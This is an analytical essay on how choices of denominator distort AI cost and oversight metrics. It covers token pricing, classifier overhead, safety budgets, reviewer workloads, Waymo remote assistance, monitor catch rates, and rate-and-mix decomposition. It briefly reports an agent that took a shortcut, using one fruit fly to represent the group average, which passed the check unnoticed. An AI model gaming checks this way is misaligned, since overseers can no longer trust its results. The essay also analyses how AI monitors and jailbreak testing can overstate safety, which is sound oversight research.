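Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs $0.20. Its successor costs $2 per million tokens but uses 200,000 on the same task. Cost per token has fallen by 80%, but the cost of the task has doubled to $0.40. The successor may also do the task better, which cost per token does not measure either.

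### Why models use more tokens

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that when reasoning was switched on, it accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens. In Epoch AI's benchmark runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied that by another 10 to 20. At the same price per token, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output with extended thinking would cost 20 to 60 times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

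Agents also reread their earlier steps at each new step, and providers charge much less for this stored ("cached") input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the token use and costs of coding agents at two levels of reasoning effort, using the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

| | Tokens, low effort | Cost, low effort | Tokens, maximum effort | Cost, maximum effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
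| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% | 94.4% | 37.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

These shares imply that a cached token costs about a tenth as much as a new input token and a fiftieth as much as an output token, so cached tokens lower the average cost per token. That average is about 25% lower at maximum effort than at low effort, although prices are the same. Extra reasoning increases spending on output, yet output is a smaller share of the total at maximum effort, so the total cost of the runs must have grown by more than 7%.

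Tokens also differ between models, because each model family splits text in its own way. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano despite a lower list price. Qwen split the same input into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer replies.

### Prices, tasks and total spending

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices between 2020 and 2026. Estimates that hold quality fixed vary widely, partly because they use different denominators. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead priced whole benchmark runs, which takes longer answers into account, and found that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Longer answers explain only part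 of the gap, since the second study also covered a later period and more models.

Despite that fall, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Buyers paid much less for last year's performance, but not for the best available.

Zhu (2026) gives more cautious estimates in *The Price of Intelligence*. Prices for the same models fell by only about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Adjusted for the greater capability of newer models, prices fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Zhu's data do not establish any decline in the price per completed task. These findings are compatible with large savings for buyers who always switch to the cheapest adequate model, the group that Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate describes.

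Cost per token can also rise when the total cost of achieving the same result falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that each scored about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million and cost about a third as much overall, which implies that each token cost nearly three times as much.

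Total spending on tokens depends on both price and use. By spring 2026, average monthly spending on tokens among business customers of the payments company Ramp had grown 13-fold since January 2025, according to Ramp (2026). In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Ramp reports that the average price its customers paid fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to $0.68 in September. At the September price, customers must use 69% more tokens than in March to spend the same amount. Some of the fall came from price cuts, but firms had also begun steering staff towards cheaper models, which lowers the average even if no model's price changes.

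Bills do not always rise. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported in November that token use had surged while spending had slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users.

### Cost per solved task

Dividing total spending by the number of tasks solved avoids the problem of unequal tokens and includes the cost of failures. In the coding-agent study, an agent given the original report of one bug fixed it about 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. Low effort is therefore cheaper per solved task only if a low-effort run costs less than about 47% as much as a high-effort run.

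Solved tasks are not equal units either. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks inherently need more compute. Suppose an agent attempts 900 small tasks at $0.10 each and 100 large ones at $5 each. It solves 810 small and 40 large tasks for $590, or $0.69 per solved task. If it declines all the large ones, it solves 810 tasks for $90, or $0.11 each. Cost per solved task falls by 84%, although each small task costs the same to attempt as before and the agent solves 40 fewer tasks.

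The measure also includes the computing cost of a wrong answer but not the damage it causes. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on 500 hard mathematics questions and found that reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per query but made far fewer errors. Suppose an ordinary model costs $0.001 per query and is right 60% of the time, while a reasoning model costs $0.05 and is right 95% of the time. The ordinary model is about 30 times cheaper per correct answer. But over 1,000 queries, the reasoning model costs $49 more and gives 350 fewer wrong answers, so it is cheaper overall if each wrong answer causes more than $0.14 in damage.

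A common alternative is to give every model the same budget and compare scores on the same tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, considers this sufficient for most purposes when scores level off at a fairly low cost. This comparison is less useful when scores keep rising with more spending, because the ranking may depend on the budget.

### How a monitor's overhead can halve

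Developers usually state the price of a safeguard as an overhead:

overhead = cost of the safeguard ÷ cost of running the model it guards

The denominator is the cost of running the model, so anything that raises it makes the model's safeguards look cheaper. The table adds a monitor to the example from the start of the section.

| Model's work | Model's cost | Monitor's cost | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
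| 20,000 tokens at $10 per million | $0.20 | $0.01 | 5% |
| 200,000 tokens at $2 per million | $0.40 | $0.01 | 2.5% |
| 20,000 tokens at $2 per million | $0.04 | $0.01 | 25% |
| 200,000 tokens at $2 per million, all read by the monitor | $0.40 | $0.10 | 25% |

The overhead halves from the first row to the second, even though the monitor's price and quality stay the same. In the third row, the model has become cheaper without using more tokens, so the same monitor's overhead is five times what it was in the first row. A company that capped safeguards at 10% of running costs would have to remove the monitor, even though the combined cost of the model and monitor had fallen from $0.21 to $0.05.

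The monitor in the last row costs $0.01 however long the task is, so it must be checking something of fixed length, such as the final answer. If it read all the agent's work at its original rate, it would cost $0.10. A low overhead may therefore mean the monitor skips most of what the agent does.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are filters that Anthropic trains to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training examples come from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic has published several figures for the classifiers' cost, using different denominators.

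| Figure | System | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 2025 classifiers | Cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 3.5% | 2026 production system | Cost of the previous generation of classifiers |
| About 1% | 2026 production system | Computation used to run Claude Opus 4 |

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated the 23.7% overhead from Anthropic's public prices and a sample of 1,000 exchanges from its consumer app, which averaged 19,323 input and 607 output tokens. One classifier read the input and another the output, both based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sonnet was then priced at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Haiku at $0.80 per million input tokens. At those prices, Sonnet cost about 6.7 cents per exchange and the classifiers about 1.6 cents.

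The result depends heavily on the length of the replies. If they were ten times as long, the classifiers would cost 2.0 cents and the model 14.9 cents. The overhead would fall from 24% to 14%, even though the classifiers would cost a quarter more.

The overhead figure also comes from a different system than the paper's best-known result, that testers found no universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly all harmful questions in a subject) in more than 3,000 estimated hours. They attacked an earlier prototype, which was built on the larger Sonnet model and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues tested the lower-overhead classifiers with automated attacks. The system blocked more than 95% of these attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

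Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduce the computation that safeguards need by screening all traffic with a probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. Only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious goes to a full classifier. They report a 40-fold reduction, but the baseline is an intermediate design that used 50% more computation than the previous generation. The new system uses 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation, which is about a 29-fold reduction.

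Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares its figure of about 1% with the earlier 23.7%. The new figure is relative to Opus 4, whose list price was five times that of the Sonnet models, so part of the drop may come from a larger denominator. If list prices roughly reflect computation, the same classifiers would use about 5% as much computation as Sonnet 4.5, the model on which Anthropic tried the system for a month. Taking 3.5% of the original 23.7% instead gives 0.8% for a Sonnet model, although the older classifiers in the two papers were not identical. Both estimates are far below 23.7%, so most of the saving does not come from the change in denominator.

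A cheaper safeguard is an improvement only if it works as well as the one it replaces. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the previous generation and one vulnerability in 198,000 queries to the production system. At the old rate, the expected number in 198,000 queries would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between rounds, which could have affected the results. The results show no sign that the cheaper system is weaker and provide only modest evidence that it is stronger.

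### Safety's share of compute and spending

Shares of a company's budget raise the same problem, although here a higher figure looks better. Epoch AI's breakdown, based on press reports, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on computation for training and research and $2.7 billion on computation for serving users. Suppose a hypothetical $200 million of the total went to safety. That would be 2.1% of all spending, 2.9% of spending on computation, or 4.9% of spending on computation for training and research. Counting only the computation for training and research more than doubles the share without funding any more safety work. Cutting the other costs to zero would have the same effect.

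Safety's share of spending can also fall while safety work expands. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a safety budget tripled every year, its share of that spending would still fall by a quarter annually.

How much a falling share of the budget matters depends on the safety work. The cost of checking replies grows with the number of replies, so a falling share may mean less thorough checking. An experiment on how models learn to deceive needs the same amount of computation however many customers the company has, so the absolute budget is more informative for that work.

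OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the compute (computing power) it had secured to date, over four years. The denominator was therefore the company's compute in mid-2023, so the pledged amount would not grow as the company acquired more. If total compute tripled every year, which is roughly how fast Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute spending has grown, the pledged amount would equal 6.7% of the total after one year and 0.7% after three.

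The timetable was also unclear. One person told Quartz that OpenAI never settled whether it meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. On the 2023 base, the first reading would mean four times as much compute as the second.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down requests for chips and that the team's total compute never came close to the pledged 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

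That percentage is hard to compare with the pledge without knowing its denominator. If it is a share of OpenAI's compute after the total had tripled from its 2023 level, 1–2% would equal 3–6% of the 2023 base, close to one year's share if the pledge meant 5% a year. But the team did not last long enough to receive four years of compute on any reading of the pledge, and Fortune's sources described refused requests, not a disagreement over how to calculate the share. Altman later restated the commitment as 20% for safety work across the whole company, which counts more work in the numerator and makes the same percentage easier to reach.

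## Oversight ratios: people per agent and the share of actions checked

A safety budget pays partly for people and programs that check what AI systems do. An oversight ratio compares that checking with the activity it covers. Three versions are common:

people per agent = people overseeing ÷ agents running

share of actions reviewed = actions reviewed ÷ all actions taken

catch rate = known problems caught ÷ all known problems

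A higher value suggests closer oversight in all three ratios, so a shrinking denominator can make oversight look better even when the amount of checking hasn't increased.

| Ratio | What can shrink the denominator |
|---|---|
| People per agent | Merging agents, counting a team of agents as one, or retiring idle agents |
| Share of actions reviewed | Bundling several actions into one, or exempting some kinds of action from review |
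| Catch rate | Staff noticing or reporting fewer problems, or a narrower definition of a problem |

### People per agent

Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) proposed the "human-agent ratio" as a new metric for companies. It warned that too many agents per person would overwhelm people's capacity for judgement, while too few would leave both people and agents underused. Microsoft expects the right balance to depend on the task.

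An agent is a poor unit for a ratio of people to agents, because one agent may sort emails while another rewrites a company's software. Developers also choose how to divide the work among agents. Magentic-One, a research system, consists of five agents that plan, write code, run it, read files and browse the web. One person watching it oversees one agent if the whole system counts as an agent, or five if each part does.

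Merging agents also improves the ratio of reviewers to agents without giving reviewers any less to check. If a company with 10 reviewers merges 1,000 agents into 100, it goes from one reviewer per 100 agents to one per 10, but the reviewers still have as much work to do. Counting actions instead of agents shows how much work is left.

| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 | 10 |
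| Agents | 1,000 | 100 |
| Actions per agent per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers per agent | 1 per 100 | 1 per 10 |
| Actions per reviewer per day | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The quantity to hold fixed in a comparison like this is the workload:

workload = actions × minutes per review

The merger doesn't change the review workload or the reviewers' capacity. If a proper review takes two minutes, reviewing 100,000 actions a day takes about 3,300 hours. Ten reviewers working seven hours a day have 70 hours in total, enough to review 2,100 actions, or 2.1%.

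A merger could still help if it made each review quicker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, point out that when several agents share a task, no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision. A reviewer who no longer had to piece together ten logs might need one minute per review instead of two. The same reviewers could then cover 4.2% of actions, double the previous share, while the number of reviewers per agent would rise tenfold.

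### How long a useful review takes

How long a review takes depends on what the reviewer must check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The five agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Looking up the answer might take a couple of minutes, but reading the log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour. At that rate, a reviewer with seven hours a day could review 14 such tasks.

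Checking only an agent's final answer can miss serious mistakes. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on data about fruit flies. The task was to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the agent's result was within the permitted margin and would have passed. The researchers found the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

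Passi and Singh conclude that for oversight to be useful, people need to understand what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a mistake spreads. A reviewer who does not meet all four conditions still counts as one person in a people-per-agent ratio.

Interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work suggest that much review is quick and partial (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*). The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Afterwards, many relied on shortcuts, such as reading the agent's plan instead of its code, trusting code that passed its tests, or skimming a summary. Some were much stricter with important software, and one read and approved every line.

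The developers also described work that a count of reviewed changes would miss. When they asked an agent to fix a mistake, they felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have altered other parts of the code. A change that takes 20 minutes to review and needs three rounds of fixes can therefore take 80 minutes of review but count as only one reviewed change.

These studies are small and share an author, Passi. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and were mostly about small tasks. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more, which probably makes thorough review harder.

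### The share of actions reviewed

The share of actions reviewed reflects workload more closely than people per agent does, but its denominator depends on what counts as an action. Suppose the company with 10 reviewers starts bundling every ten actions into one approval request, so its 100,000 daily actions become 10,000 requests. If reviewers still spend two minutes on each request, they get through 2,100 of them, and the share reviewed rises from 2.1% to 21%. But each action in a reviewed bundle gets 12 seconds of attention instead of two minutes. If reviewers still spent two minutes per action, a bundle would take 20 minutes and the share would stay at 2.1%.

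Automatic approval can completely hide a fall in review. Coding agents often ask permission before they act, but users can let them proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article on a study by Anthropic, reports that new users of Claude Code fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy.

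Suppose 1,000 sessions each contain 50 actions that would normally need permission. If 20% of sessions run on automatic approval, people decide on 40,000 of the 50,000 actions, or 80%. If that share rises to 40%, people decide on 60% of the actions. A company could still report that people answered 100% of permission requests in both cases, because the automatic sessions produced no requests.

Exempting harmless actions from review can be sensible. Reid and colleagues recommend that automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and that people review those with serious or irreversible effects. Suppose the company classes 90,000 of its 100,000 daily actions as low-risk and reviews 2,100 of the other 10,000. The share reviewed again rises from 2.1% to 21%. If reviewers used to pick actions at random, oversight has improved, because they reviewed only about 210 of the 10,000 riskier actions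 before and now review ten times as many. If they already concentrated on the riskier actions, only the denominator has changed.

Reviewers can also raise the share of actions checked by spending less time on each one. The table compares three ways for the ten reviewers to spend their 70 hours. The catch rates are invented, and the last row assumes that the riskiest tenth of actions contains 80% of the problems.

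| Method | Share of actions reviewed | Problems caught among those reviewed | Problems caught among all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds on every action | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 minutes on a random sample | 2.1% | 90% | 1.9% |
| 2 minutes on a sample of the riskiest tenth | 2.1% | 90% | 15% |

Reviewing everything catches more problems here than reviewing a random sample, but concentrating on risky actions catches three times as many as reviewing everything, in the same number of hours. The ranking would change if reviewers were better at spotting problems at a glance or if the company were worse at predicting which actions were risky. The share of actions reviewed is the same in the last two rows, so it can't be used to rank those two policies.

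Adding a person does not always improve decisions. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for testing AI agents together with the people who oversee them, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The proposal therefore treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state as an assumption, and reports a system's reliability alongside its oversight burden and running cost.

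Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable workload for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. If the workload exceeds that limit, they say the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. They also suggest tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each one and how often reviewers overrule the agent. A reviewer who approves 1,400 actions an hour spends about 2.6 seconds on each, whatever the ratio of people to agents.

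### Waymo's remote assistants

Self-driving cars offer a rare public example of a people-per-machine ratio for a large fleet. Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time. The company had 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week.

Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock for a week takes 70 × 168, or 11,760, hours of work. Dividing the weekly miles and rides by that number gives the miles and rides per hour of an assistant's time.

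| Denominator | Waymo's total | Per assistant on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the fleet | 3,000 | About 43 vehicles |
| Miles | 4 million a week | About 340 miles an hour |
| Rides | 400,000 a week | About 34 rides an hour |

Only part of the fleet is on the road at any time, since some cars are always charging, being cleaned or waiting for repairs. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, driving four million miles a week takes about 267,000 hours, so roughly 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment. That is 23 cars for each assistant, compared with 43 if the whole fleet is counted. At an average of 25 miles an hour, it would be about 14.

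Retiring 1,000 idle cars would therefore improve the fleet figure from 43 vehicles per assistant to 29, although passengers would get no more help. Buying 1,000 spare cars would raise the figure, which can be taken as evidence of weaker oversight. Some readers would welcome the increase, though, because a higher figure can also suggest that the cars need little help.

The ratio also depends on whether it counts only the assistants on duty or all those employed. If assistants work 40 hours a week, Waymo needs about 294 of them to keep 70 on duty at all times, which is one employee for every 10 vehicles.

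Waymo's assistants answer specific requests from the driving software, which can reject their advice. They do not monitor vehicles continuously, so none of these figures describes people watching cars. Some requests only concern whether a car is occupied or clean, while others involve finding a path round an obstacle. The assistants' workload is the number of requests multiplied by the time each one takes, and the number of vehicles affects it only through the requests they make.

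Staffing figures give only a loose upper limit on the number of requests. If each request took 30 seconds and assistants never paused, 70 people could answer about 1.4 million a week, or one for every 2.8 miles. The real number is presumably far lower, because a company needs spare capacity for busy periods.

### What the companies would not disclose

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven self-driving companies how often their vehicles used remote assistance, for example per mile or per trip. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, says all seven refused to give a figure. The truck company Aurora wrote only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility argued that its numbers could mislead because the industry has no standard way of measuring them. The lack of a standard is a good reason not to rank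 companies by their figures, but a company could still publish its own trend if it kept its definition fixed.

Waymo withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential. In its reply to Markey, it claimed that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile and that requests do not grow in step with mileage. Both claims could be true even if the total number of requests rose, provided mileage grew faster than requests per mile fell. Requests per mile could also fall because Waymo added easier miles, as with crash rates per mile.

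The numerator also needs a definition. Waymo says its software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. Suppose cars make 1,000 requests, resolve 900 alone and receive advice on 100. If Waymo programmed the cars to wait a few seconds longer before asking, most of the 900 might disappear. Requests per mile could fall by almost 90% while people gave as much advice as before. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its software, and this example partly supports that argument. It is also a reason to publish the number of requests that people answer.

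Motional, which runs robotaxis, reported that unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now, but it gave no totals. It credits better software for avoiding obstacles. Suppose it had 1,000 interactions in 2022, 900 of them involving obstacles. The share would fall to about 6% if obstacle cases dropped to 6 and other cases stayed at 100, or if obstacle cases stayed at 900 and other cases grew to 14,100. Motional's explanation makes the first possibility more plausible, but the percentages fit both.

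Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described something closer to a limit on workload. It tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of available robotaxis. A rule like this responds to a surge in requests even if the number of vehicles per assistant has not changed.

Workload does not measure the quality of the help. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. That exchange would count as an answered request.

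### Catch rates against known problems

AI companies increasingly use models to check other models, which lets them examine far more activity than people could read. In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use, covering tens of millions of sessions. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined 99.9% of this traffic, including the agents' actions and written reasoning. More serious alerts went to people within 30 minutes.

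The 99.9% is the share of sessions that a model checked. People saw only what the monitor passed on, which must have been a far smaller share. The missing 0.1% also matters more than its size suggests. It would be 20,000 sessions out of 20 million, and most came from unusual or local set-ups that the monitor did not yet reach, so they were not a random sample. If OpenAI stopped counting those set-ups in its traffic, the share monitored would rise toward 100% with no extra checks.

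OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every problem employees reported independently, along with others they had not reported. That is a catch rate of 100%, but the denominator includes only the problems employees reported. The other problems the monitor flagged show that this list was incomplete.

A monitor's catch rate, measured as the share of staff-reported problems it catches, can improve when staff become less observant. Suppose staff report 20 problems and the monitor catches 16 of them, missing four subtle ones. The next month, the same problems occur, but staff are busier and overlook the four subtle ones. The monitor again catches 16, but staff have reported only 16, so its catch rate rises from 80% to 100%.

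A perfect score is also weaker evidence when it is based on few reports. If reported problems were a random sample of all problems, catching 10 out of 10 would be consistent with a true catch rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. Catching 100 out of 100 would raise that limit to 97%. But reported problems are unlikely to be a random sample, because people tend to notice conspicuous ones, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to flag. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence that the monitor rarely misses problems an attentive colleague would notice, but much weaker evidence about problems that nobody noticed.

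Facebook's reports on hate speech contained a similar gap. The company published a proactive rate, the share of the hate speech it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. The rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% in late 2020. It was easy to mistake for the share of all hate speech that Facebook acted on. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents with an estimate of only 3–5% for that share.

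The two figures are compatible. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. Facebook's software finds 285, and the company removes another 15 after users report them. The proactive rate is 285 out of 300, or 95%, although Facebook has removed only 3% of the hateful posts. If the company ignored 10 of the 15 user reports, the proactive rate would rise to 285 out of 290, or 98%, even though 10 more hateful posts would stay online.

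Facebook responded to the criticism by pointing to prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which it put at about 0.05%. Prevalence includes hate speech that Facebook failed to remove, because the company estimates it from a sample of views. It is therefore a better guide to what users see, though dilution can still lower it if people watch many more harmless videos.

Companies can get a more dependable denominator by planting errors. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting outputs known to be bad into the work sent to reviewers for approval, then counting how many they catch. Companies can also use real mistakes from the past, if someone first takes enough time to establish the right answer. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors when they have plenty of time, but only 20 of the same 50 at their normal workload, the fall from 90% to 40% measures the effect of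 the workload, because the denominator is 50 in both cases. The result applies only to the kinds of error the company planted, and a company that replaced subtle errors with obvious ones would see its catch rate rise even if its reviewers were no more careful.

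## How to detect an improvement that comes from the denominator

Planting errors keeps the denominator fixed, but most safety ratios come from cases that change over time. The most reliable check is to run the old and new versions on the same cases. An analyst who no longer has the old version or the old cases can still learn a lot from counts, in four steps.

| Step | Question | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
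| 1 | Did the denominator move? | The numerator and denominator separately, for both periods or both versions |
| 2 | How much of the change comes from a different mix of cases? | Cases and failures in each group of cases, before and after |
| 3 | Does the result depend on the choice of denominator? | Totals for every other plausible measure of exposure |
| 4 | Could the change be noise? | Both counts for each user, prompt or other independent unit |

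### Testing whether the denominator moved

In an online experiment, a company gives a new version of a product to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. A difference in a ratio is easy to interpret only if the new version leaves the denominator unchanged, which is called the stable denominator assumption. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* gives an example of how this assumption can fail, similar to Spotify's skip rate. A bad change drives away the less active users, and revenue per user rises because the remaining users spend more on average.

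The first step is therefore to test the denominator separately, and to study both the numerator and the denominator if the denominator has changed. The same paper simulated an experiment in which the new version affected the denominator. Across 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence intervals from a method that assumed a stable denominator never contained the true effect, while those from a method without that assumption contained it about 94% of the time. When the denominator was stable, the method without the assumption removed nearly as much variance as the method with it (70.7% compared with 71.4%).

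Anyone who studies the counts separately must also decide whether each one should rise or fall. Jeunen and Ustimenko found that ratios such as likes per video play often moved significantly in the opposite direction to their company's main measure of success, because the company wanted both counts to increase. A security team could have the same problem with the share of discovered flaws that it fixes. If it finds 45% more flaws and fixes 30% more, the share falls by about 10%, although both changes are welcome.

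The people behind a denominator can also change. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Measure Your App*, describe an experiment with notifications at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, that seemed to alter the app's speed even though it had nothing to do with speed. The notifications had changed who opened the app, and someone who never opens it has no opening time to measure. Their test compares the share of users with at least one measurement in each group. They applied it to 11 speed metrics in 61 experiments, and in more than 20% of the experiments most of the metrics failed. (They had picked experiments that changed how often people used the app, so the failure rate is probably lower in general.)

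The same test works for a chatbot. Suppose 10,000 users get the old version and 10,000 get the new one, and 60% of the first group and 54% of the second ask at least one medical question. The standard error of that difference is about 0.7 points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two versions' rates of harmful replies per medical question are then measured on different sets of people.

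A comparison between two calendar periods has no random assignment, so the denominator may change for reasons unrelated to the system. The analyst can still compare the denominator's size in the two periods and list the products, user groups and types of request that entered or left it. The next step is necessary even if the size is constant, because easy cases may have replaced hard ones.

### Splitting the change into rate and mix

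In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two rates into components. Demographers could use it to calculate how much of a gap in death rates came from different risks at each age and how much from one population being older. The method works equally well for an AI system's failure rates.

Divide the cases into groups. Let w be a group's share of all cases and r its failure rate, with 0 for the old period and 1 for the new. The overall rate R is the sum of w × r over the groups, and

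R₁ − R₀ = Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (w₀ + w₁)/2 + Σ (w₁ − w₀) × (r₀ + r₁)/2

The first sum is the rate part, the change due to different failure rates within groups. The second is the mix part, the change due to different group sizes. Multiplying out the brackets leaves Σ w₁r₁ − Σ w₀r₀, so the two parts add up exactly to the total change.

Suppose a model fails 2% of a test's 500 easy cases and 10% of its 500 hard ones. It fails 10 + 50 = 60 of 1,000 cases, or 6%. The evaluator then adds 1,000 easy cases, and the model fails 2% of those too. It now fails 30 + 50 = 80 of 2,000, or 4%.

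| Group | Share of cases | Failure rate | Rate part | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% → 75% | 2% → 2% | 0 | +0.5 points |
| Hard | 50% → 25% | 10% → 10% | 0 | −2.5 points |
| All | 100% | 6% → 4% | 0 | −2.0 points |

The whole fall is mix, and the number of failures has risen by a third. (The +0.5 does not mean that adding easy cases pushed the rate up. Only the total of the mix column has a clear meaning, because one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks.)

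*Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) applies the same idea to life expectancy and describes the mix part as the part that disappears when both populations have the same weights. A fall that consists entirely of mix therefore comes from the denominator, provided that the groups capture every relevant difference between the cases.

An older method needs only the total number of new failures, without a breakdown by group. The analyst multiplies the number of new cases in each group by that group's old failure rate and adds up the results. The sum is the number of failures expected if the system had not changed, which in the example is 1,500 × 2% + 500 × 10% = 80. The model failed exactly 80 cases, so it performed as before. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces this method to the eighteenth century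 and mentions its use for English birth rates when the records did not give mothers' ages.

This method works well for comparing one system before and after a change, but it can mislead when ranking several systems, because each system's score depends on its own mix of cases. The statistician Udny Yule pointed this out in 1934 and called the method "hardly a method of standardisation at all". To rank systems, the analyst should apply every system's group rates to one common mix.

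### Simpson's paradox and the choice of groups

Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend that holds in every group reverses once the groups are combined. Suppose the model in the last example also gets worse. It now fails 3% of the 1,500 easy cases and 12% of the 500 hard ones, which is 45 + 60 = 105 failures, or 5.25%. The overall rate has fallen from 6% even though the model does worse on both easy and hard cases. Kitagawa's formula gives a rate effect of +1.375 percentage points and a mix effect of −2.125, for a total change of −0.75. At the old rates, the new mix of cases would produce 80 failures, so 105 is 31% more than expected.

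Part of this change comes from rates and mix moving together, and the formula splits that part equally between the two. Kitagawa also gave a three-part version that lists it separately as an interaction, which here gives +1.5 for rate, −2.0 for mix and −0.25 for the interaction. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), a study of how exposed jobs are to AI, uses the three-part version for its main results and the two-part version as an alternative. If the two versions lead to different conclusions, the interaction is large enough to need its own explanation.

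Splitting cases into groups is not always right, however. In his 1951 paper, Edward Simpson gave the same table two interpretations. In one, the table describes a medical treatment, its outcome and the patients' sex, and the separate results for men and women are correct. In the other, a baby has played with a pack of cards and dirtied the red cards and the court cards more than the rest. Sorting the pack into clean and dirty cards makes colour and court cards appear linked, though they are not linked in the full pack. Keiding and Clayton conclude that an analyst may group cases by causes but not by effects.

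For AI tests, this means grouping cases by features that were settled before the system responded, such as the subject of a prompt or an outside expert's rating of its difficulty. Suppose an evaluator instead calls a task "hard" if the model spends more than ten minutes on it. The old version fails 10 of 500 easy tasks and 50 of 500 hard ones. A slower version fails the same tasks but takes more than ten minutes on 100 of the easy ones, including 5 that it fails, so those 100 are now labeled hard. The failure rate falls from 2% to 1.25% on easy tasks (5 of 400) and from 10% to 9.2% on hard ones (55 of 600). Kitagawa's formula would give an improvement of 0.8 points, canceled out by a harder mix of tasks, even though only the labels had changed.

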